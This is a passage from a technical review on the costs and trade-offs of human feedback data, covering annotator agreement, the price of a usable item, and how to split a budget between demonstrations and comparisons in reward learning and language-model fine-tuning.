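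High agreement between annotators can hide the cost of discarded ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers took several steps, including collecting up to five ratings per answer and keeping the three that agreed best. A team that buys five ratings and keeps three pays two-thirds more than the size of the final dataset suggests.

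*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did the same with three to five judgements per comparison. It also dropped any comparison for which even the three closest judgements differed widely or any annotator found neither answer valid. Its kappa of 0.89 covers only the remaining comparisons, so a planner shouldn't expect two new annotators to agree that well.

### Disagreement as a cost

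Without such filtering, even experts often disagree. Professionals agreed with each other on 71% of the GDPval comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers generally saw different versions of the documents. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a fourth crowd worker matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie.

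Disagreement raises the number of comparisons that a team has to buy. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the better output with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. As a rough rule, the number of comparisons that teach as much as one error-free comparison is

$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

At 71% agreement, each annotator is right about 82% of the time, and the team needs about 2.4 comparisons to match one error-free comparison. At 60% agreement, it needs five. The rule overestimates the number needed when two outputs are nearly tied, because a split vote then correctly shows that they are about equally good. It underestimates the number when annotators share a bias, because they then agree on wrong answers. Demonstrations have no equivalent figure, since two good writers will produce different texts. Their noise is uneven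 quality, and somebody has to read them to find it.

Repeat labels reduce noise with diminishing returns. If each annotator is right 82% of the time, the majority of three is right about 92% of the time. With majority voting, three labels on one pair are worth only about 1.7 labels on separate pairs, so labeling new pairs is usually better for training data.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports this with three collections of emotion labels. For predicting how a panel of annotators would label an item, a second extra label helped a little over a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, significantly in 14 of them.

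Repeat labels are still useful for catching careless annotators and building a trustworthy test set, but they can't settle every case. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), even trained annotators kept finding pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge confidently.

### From minutes to the price of a usable item

These costs fit into one formula:

$$\text{price of a usable item} = \frac{T\,w\,(1+h) + g}{u}$$

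Here $T$ is the total paid hours of everyone who writes, judges or checks the item, and $w$ is the hourly pay. The overhead $h$ covers platform fees and management as a share of wages, $g$ is the cost of generating outputs, and $u$ is the share of items the team can use. The formula excludes recruitment and training, which are treated as a set-up cost.

For text, $g$ is usually tiny. GPT-5's attempts at the GDPval tasks cost roughly 76 cents each, about 1/474 of the cost of the professionals' work, while judging one attempt cost \$86.

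Suppose a hypothetical project pays \$30 an hour. Writing a demonstration takes 24 minutes, and a second person spends six minutes checking it. A comparison takes each annotator two minutes. The team rejects one demonstration in ten. It also rejects one comparison in five because the drafts are unusable or too close to call.

| | Demonstration | Comparison, one label | Comparison, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
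| Paid time | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wages | \$15.00 | \$1.00 | \$3.00 |
| Wages plus 20% overhead | \$18.00 | \$1.20 | \$3.60 |
| Generating two drafts | none | \$0.01 | \$0.01 |
| Share of items kept | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Price of a usable item | \$20.00 | \$1.51 | \$4.51 |

One demonstration costs as much as 13 comparisons if each comparison gets one label, but only as much as four to five if each gets three. The number of labels per comparison changes this ratio far more than the overhead or the rejected items do.

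Collecting three labels per pair also raises the budget at which comparisons overtake demonstrations. Demonstrations cost \$20 each, as in the earlier invented example, so the error curves from that example apply here. Comparisons overtake demonstrations at about \$330 with single labels, but only at about \$1,100 with three labels per pair, even if each triple-labelled pair counts as 1.7 single-labelled ones. A team with \$700 should therefore collect comparisons if it labels each pair once and demonstrations if it would label each pair three times.

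## Demonstrations or comparisons when the aim is to learn a reward

The crossover budgets of \$330 and \$1,100 come from invented error curves. The closest thing to a proof that real curves cross comes from research on robots and simulated agents that learn a reward and then plan their own actions. An agent with the right reward can act sensibly even where nobody has shown it what to do. Larian and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward, which lets them measure how much each format narrows the set of possible rewards.

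### Feedback as a set of constraints

They describe a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as the distance covered on each kind of ground. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\Phi(\xi)$. The learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. If a person prefers $\xi^+$ to $\xi^-$, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

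Larian and colleagues limit the length of $w$ to 1, so with two features the possible weights fill a disc. Each constraint cuts the disc along a line through its centre and removes one side. The cuts leave a wedge, and the share of the disc it covers measures how ambiguous the reward still is. With more features, the wedge becomes a cone and volume replaces area.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a yard by one of four routes. The true reward is −1 for each metre of paving and −3 for each metre of grass, because wheels damage the lawn.

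| Route | Metres of paving | Metres of grass | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Corner cut | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Detour | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Straight across | 0 | 6 | 18 |

Let $p$ and $g$ be the learner's estimates of the two costs. A person who demonstrates the path implicitly prefers it to each of the three other routes, which gives three inequalities. The corner cut gives $10p \le 4p + 3g$, so grass costs at least twice as much as paving. The detour shows that paving has a cost, and the third route adds nothing new. Together, the inequalities leave 7.4% of the disc. A single comparison gives one inequality, which always leaves half.

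In a longer task, a demonstration constrains the reward at every state it passes through, because the person could have acted differently there. One demonstration can therefore give dozens of constraints, though many will overlap.

More demonstrations in the yard add nothing, since the path is always the best route, whether the penalty for grass is 3 or 30 times that for paving. Comparisons can narrow the range. If a person prefers the corner cut to the detour, the penalty for grass is at most 4 times that for paving, and if they prefer the detour to going straight across, it is at least 2.67 times. If a team draws its comparisons at random from the six possible pairs, with repeats allowed, the average share of the disc left is as follows.

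| Number of queries | Left by demonstrations | Left by comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 19% |
| 6 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 7.4% | 1.8% |

In this example the ranking changes at six queries. Demonstrations have a high floor, and comparisons start far behind but have a low one.

### Why unlimited comparisons leave the smallest region

Proposition 1 of Larian and colleagues states the general result. Let $H_{\text{demo}}$ be the weights consistent with every possible demonstration in an environment, and $H_{\text{comparison}}$ the weights consistent with every possible comparison. Then

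$$H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{demo}}$$

and the volume of the comparison region is strictly smaller.

The proof has two steps. First, each constraint from a demonstration requires a best trajectory to be at least as good as another from the same starting point. Comparing those two trajectories gives the same constraint, so weights that satisfy all the comparisons also satisfy all the demonstrations. Second, demonstrations don't directly compare two trajectories that are both worse than the best, so some weights can fit every demonstration and still rank such a pair incorrectly. A comparison of the pair eliminates those weights.

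The second step requires at least one pair whose order the demonstrations do not determine. If the yard had only two routes, demonstrating the better one and choosing it in a comparison would give the same inequality, and the two regions would be equal. Larian and colleagues assume the environment is not degenerate in this way.

They prove similar results for two other formats. In a correction, a person edits the robot's trajectory into a better one. This ranks two trajectories from the same starting point. Neither has to be the best, so corrections can rank mediocre routes, as comparisons can. Comparisons have the advantage only when they can also rank trajectories from different starting points. The robot in the yard always starts from the same place, so unlimited corrections would leave the same 1.8% as unlimited comparisons.

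An emergency stop is more limited because it shows only that halting was better than carrying on, and the resulting constraint involves only features that appear along that one trajectory. For example, stopping the robot on the paved detour gives no information about the reward for grass. In Larian and colleagues' example gridworld, unlimited stops leave the largest region, followed by demonstrations, corrections and comparisons.

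### The reversal at budgets that people can afford

To test budgets short of the limit, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each format in that gridworld, which has two features, and repeated each draw 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights at every budget. A single demonstration already left a very narrow region, and more of them barely helped. Comparisons left a much larger region at first and came close to demonstrations only from about 15 queries. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much wider regions.

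Larian and colleagues describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations, but they concede that the crossover is only partial at these budgets. They proved the reversal in the limit but did not observe it. A full crossover must occur somewhere beyond 20 queries in this gridworld, because unlimited comparisons do better there than unlimited demonstrations, but we cannot tell from the sweep whether it comes at 25 queries or 2,500. The simulations by Jeon and colleagues, also on small grid maps, remain the more direct evidence that the ranking can change within a practical budget.

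Three simplifications affect where the crossover falls. The first is that the sweep counts every query as equally expensive. One demonstration narrowed down the weights about as much as 15 to 20 comparisons did, so comparisons would be competitive almost from the start if each cost a fifteenth as much as a demonstration. In the hypothetical project with single labels, a demonstration cost 13 times as much as a comparison, which is close to that ratio.

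The choice of queries matters as much, because random comparisons waste effort on pairs whose order is already clear. In the yard, the two comparisons that bracket the penalty for grass are enough to narrow the disc to 1.8%, so a team that picked them would do better than demonstrations after two queries instead of six.

Finally, the geometric analysis makes the strong assumption that teachers never make mistakes. Every constraint is absolute, so one wrong answer would permanently remove the true reward from the region of possible rewards. Real learners have to weight constraints by their estimated reliability, and the result then depends on which format is noisier. The analysis also assumes that the features are known and few, which is not true for a language model.

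### When a smaller region changes behaviour

Less ambiguity about the reward doesn't always improve behaviour. Every set of weights consistent with a demonstration of the path makes the robot take the path, so narrowing the region from 7.4% to 1.8% of the disc doesn't change what the robot does in that yard.

It can matter in a second yard, where the choice is between 10 metres of paving and a 4-metre shortcut over grass. If paving has a penalty of 1 per metre, a learner given only the first demonstration might set the penalty for grass at 2.2 and take the shortcut, for a true penalty of 12 instead of 10. A learner given all the comparisons would set it to at least 2.67 and stay on the paving.

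A demonstration in the second yard would also have shown that the penalty per metre is at least 2.5 times as high for grass as for paving. In a third yard, with a choice of 14 metres of paving or 4 of grass, the person would cross the grass, which shows that the ratio is at most 3.5. These two demonstrations leave 1.6% of the disc, slightly less than every possible comparison in the first yard would leave. A team can lower the floor for demonstrations by collecting them in more varied places.

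Larian and colleagues prove that feedback from varied environments is sometimes the only way to resolve ambiguity about the reward. If trajectories in one environment never differ in some respect that matters in another, no amount of feedback of any format from the first can determine the reward. For example, a yard without steps cannot reveal how much the robot should avoid steps. They prove the result by changing the reward weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, until the ranking of some pair of trajectories in the second reverses. In 200 randomly generated layouts of six cells each, the ambiguity left after all optimal demonstrations varied markedly from one layout to another.

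They then tested behaviour directly by generating 50 grids with the same reward but different layouts, holding out 10, and measuring regret on those 10. An algorithm selected the training grids that revealed the most new constraints, then the most informative queries within them. Rewards learned from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons led to zero or nearly zero regret, both on plain grids and on grids with lava to avoid. Emergency stops did almost as well on the held-out grids, but their average regret across all 50 lava grids was 0.188, compared with zero for the other three formats.

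When queries were spread at random over the grids, regret was higher for every format, and the ranking of formats depended on the task. Demonstrations did comparatively well. Emergency stops did better than comparisons on the lava grids because people stop an agent just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch.

These results suggest that the choice of queries and environments can matter more than the choice of format. The formats may still differ in efficiency, because the algorithm adds queries until it has covered every constraint, and some formats may need more of them. It needed an average of about 5 grids for demonstrations and 7 for comparisons. The near-zero regrets show what good selection could achieve, but a team shouldn't expect to match them. The algorithm relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, and a team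 that knew it would have little need to collect feedback.

### One demonstration, then comparisons

A robot that doesn't know the reward can still choose its questions well if it keeps track of what it has learned. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed DemPref, which uses demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and comparisons to refine the estimate. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Their robot assigns a probability to every set of weights instead of discarding some, so a mistaken answer lowers the probability of the true reward but doesn't eliminate it.

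After the demonstrations, the robot repeatedly asks the person to choose between two trajectories. It selects each pair to maximize expected information gain, which is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer but the person can answer easily. Two nearly identical trajectories make a poor pair because the person's answer would be close to random.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations and $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ for the answers to the robot's questions, the total information about the weights splits into two parts:

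$$I(w;\,D,q_1,q_2,\ldots) = I(w;\,D) + I(w;\,q_1,q_2,\ldots\mid D)$$

The first part is the same no matter when the person gives the demonstrations, because they don't depend on what the robot knows. Questions that take the demonstrations into account can improve the second part and cannot make it worse. In the yard, a robot that has seen the path demonstrated already knows that the penalty for grass is at least twice the penalty for paving. It can skip the choice between the corner cut and going straight across, which would only show that the penalty for grass is at least 1.33 times as large, and ask about the corner cut and the detour instead.

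The argument is sound for one question but looser for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time, and those choices do not always produce the best series. In simulations of four tasks with 100 runs each, Bıyık and colleagues found that starting with the demonstration was consistently better than adding it later, though the differences were small. Leaving the demonstration out was much worse, especially when the robot had asked few questions.

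With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, simulated users taught the reward as accurately as with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. The demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, a range that includes the 15 to 20 in the gridworld. An older rule selected these comparisons, and it often produces pairs the person can hardly tell apart. Better-chosen comparisons might reduce the number that a demonstration replaces.

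Additional demonstrations were less useful than the first. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped throughout the lunar-landing task but only early in the driving task. For the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are hard to produce with an arm, and several poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong reward. Switching to comparisons after a single demonstration can therefore be worthwhile, at least when the demonstrator is clumsy and the reward depends on only a few features.

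A study with 15 people and a physical robot arm supports this. Each participant taught the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, amounts that had worked about equally well for a simulated user. Participants thought the robot did the task better after the mixture, and they preferred that method for future use. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, and after five demonstrations the robot often didn't try to reach its goal. Participants didn't find the mixture easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The study shows how badly noisy demonstrations can do, but it tested only one budget, so more demonstrations might have closed the gap.

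Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts the cost of each possible question from its expected information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every question. If a team sets the cost of each question at 0.2 bits and the person never errs, the robot should stop once it can predict the answer to every question with about 97% confidence. In simulations, the rule ended the questioning close to the best moment. The cost is hard to set in practice because a team has to decide how many dollars a bit of information about the reward is worth.

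### A theory that requires both formats

Developers of language models also start with demonstrations, in their case partly because the model trained on these demonstrations generates the outputs that people compare. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a simplified version of the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

The analysis guarantees a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ if the team has enough of both formats. In an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $H$ steps, the minimum numbers are of the order

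$$N_{\text{demo}} \gtrsim \frac{H^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon}, \qquad N_{\text{comparison}} \gtrsim \frac{\zeta\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon}$$

where the notation leaves out constants and logarithms. The factor $\zeta$ is large when people's choices can be nearly certain, because a near-certain choice reveals little about how much better the winner was. Under the Bradley–Terry model it grows roughly as $e^H$ in the worst case, so it is about 22,000 for a task with 10 steps.

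Both minimums are proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so halving the target regret doubles both. This theory therefore gives no reason to shift the mixture towards comparisons as the budget grows. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so fewer demonstrations or comparisons could be enough in practice.

In this analysis, demonstrations also reduce the amount of practice the learner needs during reinforcement learning. That amount is proportional to $1/(N_{\text{demo}}\,\varepsilon^2)$, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves it. Practice uses computing time and no further human feedback, but it can be expensive for a physical robot.

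Whether the comparisons are worth collecting depends on the expert. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the required demonstrations already bring imitation to a regret of order $\varepsilon$, and comparisons don't improve the guarantee. If the expert's behaviour varies and is slightly suboptimal, the same number of demonstrations guarantees only a regret of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and adding comparisons brings it down to order $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, ten times the target. The theory assumes that the expert's own regret is at most $\varepsilon/15$, so it doesn't cover people who can judge work far better than they can produce it.

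### Tests with several kinds of feedback

Two sets of experiments tested both demonstrations and comparisons in more realistic tasks, with simulated people. Metz and colleagues used ten environments, including running robots, a robot arm and highway driving. They trained reward models on 10,000 items of each format, each up to 50 steps long. Other formats matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments. Demonstrations did best in one where a simulated robot learns to swim. Descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions, did well most often, but people would find them hard to supply.

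Metz and colleagues used only one amount of data, so their results can't show a crossover. They also found that how closely a learned reward tracked the true one hardly predicted how well an agent trained on it performed. A simulated humanoid performed almost as well as the expert with rewards that matched the true reward poorly, particularly those from demonstrations, while a four-legged robot did badly with rewards that matched it well. A plot of reward accuracy against budget could therefore put the crossover in the wrong place, or show one that makes no difference to behaviour.

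*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops in a single statistical model, with a separate description of how people produce each feedback format. The model received many more comparisons than demonstrations. The scores below are averages over ten runs, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

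| Task | Demonstrations / comparisons | Demonstrations only | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 1 / 64 | 80.4 | 59.2 | 80.1 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 1 / 64 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 1 / 64 | 46.5 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 4 / 256 | 99.7 | 74.4 | 99.0 |
| Balancing a pole | 4 / 256 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 32 / 256 | 115.7 | 47.5 | 75.6 |

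Demonstrations did better in five of the six tasks, although comparisons outnumbered them by 8 to 1 in the last and 64 to 1 in the others. At those ratios, demonstrations would be better value in most of these tasks even if each cost several times as much as a comparison. The exception was the task with the trap, possibly because a demonstration that avoids the trap reveals little about how bad it is, whereas comparisons can include trajectories that fall in. That explanation fits the geometry, but Baur and colleagues did not test it. They also used only one budget per task, so they could not see whether more comparisons would have changed the ranking in the other tasks.

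Using both formats was rarely better than using the better one alone, and in the landing task it was much worse than demonstrations alone. All four formats together did best overall, with scores between 93.5 and 100, but some of that advantage came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of items fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single format in the pendulum, pole and landing tasks. On the grids, using one informative format for all the items often did better.

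The advantage of demonstrations also depended on knowing how reliable the demonstrator was. Baur and colleagues made simulated people noisier than the model assumed. On the grid with a cliff, the score for demonstrations fell from 80.4 to 15.0, while the score for comparisons fell only from 59.2 to 46.9, so the ranking reversed without any change in the budget. On the grid with a rare reward, both scores collapsed, to 9.9 for demonstrations and 20.0 for comparisons, a difference well within the variation between runs. Combining all four formats retained at least 90% of the original score on both grids when comparisons were unexpectedly noisy, but unexpectedly noisy demonstrations cut the combined score to 38.1 on the cliff grid and 50.0 on the rare-reward grid.

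## Dividing a language-model budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect both demonstrations and comparisons, so they have to decide how to split the budget between them. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this split with more than 1,000 training runs, and their work is the main evidence that the best split changes with the size of the budget.

### Five splits at budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples

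The experiments started with base models, which had been trained on ordinary text but not on feedback. Most runs used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Further runs used models as small as 1 billion parameters to test whether the pattern depended on size. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples in each budget, and comparisons made up the rest. For instance, with 10,000 examples and 25% demonstrations, a model trained on 2,500 demonstrations by SFT and then on 7,500 comparisons by DPO. Each model trained for one of four tasks.

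| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising forum posts | Summaries that people wrote | People's choices between two summaries | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference |
| Helpfulness | The answer with the highest human ratings | The highest-rated answer against the lowest-rated one | How often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference |
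| Following instructions | Synthetic answers | Synthetic pairs | Accuracy on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was correct | A Llama model's solutions, which GPT-4o scored | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

People wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons only in the summarisation task. In the helpfulness task, both came from the same human ratings, so that experiment compares two ways of using ratings.

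SFT alone did best with budgets below about 1,000 examples. Above that, mixtures did best, often with a larger share of comparisons as the budget grew. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced DPO with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. They state the advantage of mixtures most firmly for budgets above 10,000 examples, so the change may be gradual. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

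In the two tasks that GPT-4o judged, small gaps between splits could easily be due to chance, because with 500 test prompts the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A model's verdict may also differ from a person's. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) checked a different model judge on 50 pairs of outputs per task and found that it agreed with each of two human annotators 66% to 78% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs, so the judge was roughly as good as a second person. This doesn't rule out a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers.

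On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The larger collection had twelve times as many demonstrations (15,000 against 1,250) and a third more comparisons (5,000 against 3,750). We would expect such similar results if extra demonstrations barely reduced error after the first thousand or so.

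The mathematics result probably exaggerates how quickly the benefit of adding demonstrations shrinks. The demonstrations were all solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, so a set of 15,000 contains about two solutions per problem on average. A second solution to the same problem is likely to teach the model less than a solution to a new one.

### The cold start

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, without any demonstrations, the small models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, where much depends on style, but it improved only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved results steadily at every model size. Raghavendra and colleagues call the failure of preference finetuning on a base model the cold-start problem.

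They read answers to 50 of the mathematics problems to find out what was going wrong. In one problem, one pair of heels costs \$33, another costs \$66, and a pair of boots costs \$5 more than both together, so the boots cost \$104.

| Training given to the base model | Its answer |
|---|---|
| None | The boots cost \$200, with no working |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered lines of algebra that repeat themselves and never reach an answer |
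| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but it subtracts the \$5 and gets \$94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the correct \$104 |

The base model often gave answers without steps, even when instructed to include them. Training on comparisons led it to write longer answers, averaging 568 characters against 457 in the training data, but the extra text was mostly rambling. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, its answers averaged 446 characters and followed the required format.

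In *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra explains that a little SFT teaches the model to reason in steps, even if the steps are often wrong. Preference finetuning can then use its weaker signal to make the steps more accurate. Without SFT, preference finetuning also has to change the style of the answers, even though DPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

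Weakening that penalty helped only slightly in mathematics, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation. The pairs may also be part of it. A Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations wrote the solutions, so both solutions in a pair were probably laid out in steps. Training on such pairs would then teach a base model little about laying out its work. The mathematics runs "without demonstrations" therefore also depended on 1,000 demonstrations that did not count towards their budget.

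With a total of 10,000 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues reduced the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to 100 and then to none. Even a small number produced a large improvement in mathematics, while the benefit in instruction following grew more gradually. They report that spending under 10% of the budget on SFT produced a gain of "15–20%" on GSM8K, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. From a starting accuracy of 40%, a gain of 15 to 20 points would give 55% to 60%, while a relative gain would give only 46% to 48%.

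*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) reports that the version of a model that scores highest after SFT is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, because it has drifted too far from the base model. A team that continues SFT until the model's test score peaks may therefore do too much of it.

A team that has only comparisons can still avoid a cold start by using the winning outputs as demonstrations. Banerjee and colleagues trained all their models this way, running SFT on the winners and then DPO on the same pairs. They did not test whether separate demonstrations would have worked better. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided using the same prompts for demonstrations and comparisons because this had weakened results in their early experiments.

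### How prices change the best split

Raghavendra and colleagues assumed equal prices for demonstrations and comparisons, but they also replotted their results for mathematics and instruction following on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. A ratio of 10:1 means that a demonstration costs as much as ten comparisons. At most of these ratios, it was better to spend more on comparisons after some initial SFT. A larger share of demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison.

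The 5,000-example collection that matches the performance of the 20,000-example one costs a quarter as much if demonstrations and comparisons have the same price. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, the smaller collection costs about a tenth as much as the larger one, which is mostly demonstrations. Even if a comparison costs five times as much as a demonstration, the smaller collection costs half as much.

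Prices also change the budget at which mixtures start to outperform SFT alone. Suppose that 1,000 demonstrations teach a model as much as 250 demonstrations and 750 comparisons. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, the mixture costs about a third as much as the demonstrations alone, so mixtures would lead at considerably smaller budgets. If a comparison costs five times as much as a demonstration, the mixture costs four times as much, and SFT alone would lead up to larger budgets. The hypothetical project priced earlier, where one demonstration cost as much as 4 to 13 comparisons, is much closer to the first case.

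### How exact the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* how much a team loses by choosing a split that is not quite the best. They used the same four tasks and five splits, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

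They followed SFT with either DPO or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, four in these experiments, and a program or a reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. If one answer out of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A GRPO budget is spent on prompts with a way of scoring the answers, and nobody has to compare outputs. The DPO runs are therefore the relevant ones for deciding how to divide money between demonstrations and human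 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues define the near-optimal region as all the splits that come within a chosen tolerance of the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B)=\Big\{s\in[0,1] : P(N,s,B)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{s'}P(N,s',B)\Big\}$$

$P(N,s,B)$ is the performance of a model of size $N$ trained with budget $B$ when a share $s$ of the budget goes to demonstrations and the rest to comparisons. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from the best score, as a percentage of that score. Suppose that shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% lead to scores of 44, 60, 62, 58 and 50. With a 10% tolerance, any score of at least 55.8 is acceptable, so the acceptable shares run from 25% to 75%, half the range. With a 5% tolerance they run only from 25% to 50%, and with a 2% tolerance only the 50% share is acceptable.

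In the experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the region at a 10% tolerance covered 55% to 75% of the range of splits for most tasks, averaged over budgets of at least 5,000 examples. A team with that much data can therefore choose a moderately wrong split and still get most of the benefit.

A 10% tolerance is generous, however. If the best split reaches an accuracy of 80%, a split that reaches 72% also counts as near-optimal, although its model makes 40% more errors. The near-optimal region can also be wide because training made little difference. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 afterwards. At a 10% tolerance, any score above about 2.07 is near-optimal, so a split could qualify even if training barely improved the model.

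The region of acceptable splits usually widened as models grew, partly because the tolerance was defined as a percentage. Larger models score higher, so 10% of their best score is a larger margin. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin instead, the widening largely remained for Qwen models but weakened for Llama models. For the largest Llama model in mathematics, only one of the five splits was acceptable.

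Price also affects the width of the region. In mathematics and summarisation, the region generally widened as the price of a demonstration rose from one to ten times that of a comparison. In a mathematics test where comparisons cost twice as much as demonstrations, it shrank to a single split for the smaller Llama models. The split may therefore need to be chosen more carefully when comparisons are expensive, for example because an expert has to read two long documents.

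Both research groups trained in stages. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed fitting a single reward to demonstrations and comparisons at once while training the language model to maximise it. They report the largest advantage over staged methods when one kind of data is scarce or poor. If that holds generally, an unbalanced split of the budget would do less harm with joint training, though joint training requires more computation.

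### A test on a small model

Since the best split varies between tasks, Wang and colleagues propose finding a good one with a small model from the same family:

1. Train the small model with each of the five splits, using the same total budget as for the large model.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%.
3. Find the lowest and highest shares of demonstrations that stay within the tolerance, and use their midpoint for the large model.

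They applied this procedure to their existing runs on Llama and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The chosen split fell within the large model's own near-optimal region in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and in 97.1% with a 10% tolerance.

A high success rate is less impressive when the range that counts as success is wide, so the useful comparison is with dividing the budget in half. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for three combinations of task and model family.

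| Task and model family | Small-model test, 5% tolerance | Half and half, 5% tolerance | Small-model test, 10% tolerance | Half and half, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

An even split often performed within 10% of the best split, but in 40% to 80% of cases it did not come within 5%. If a team can't accept a loss of several per cent, the choice of split therefore matters, and an even split isn't a safe default.

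The test saves computing but not annotation. Training the small model on all five splits took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about \$2, the same as a single run of the 8-billion-parameter model. But one split uses only demonstrations and another uses only comparisons, so a team testing all five at a budget of 10,000 examples needs 10,000 of each type, twice the total it planned to collect. Without those two splits, it still needs 7,500 of each.

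The procedure is therefore most useful to a team that already has plenty of data for a similar task or can generate synthetic data resembling what its annotators would produce. A team without either would have to run the test at a smaller budget, and Wang and colleagues give little reason to trust results from fewer than 5,000 examples.

### What happens below 5,000 examples

Raghavendra and colleagues reported that the ranking changes at about 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues excluded budgets below 5,000 from their main analysis because the results were too noisy, so that analysis can't confirm or refute this.

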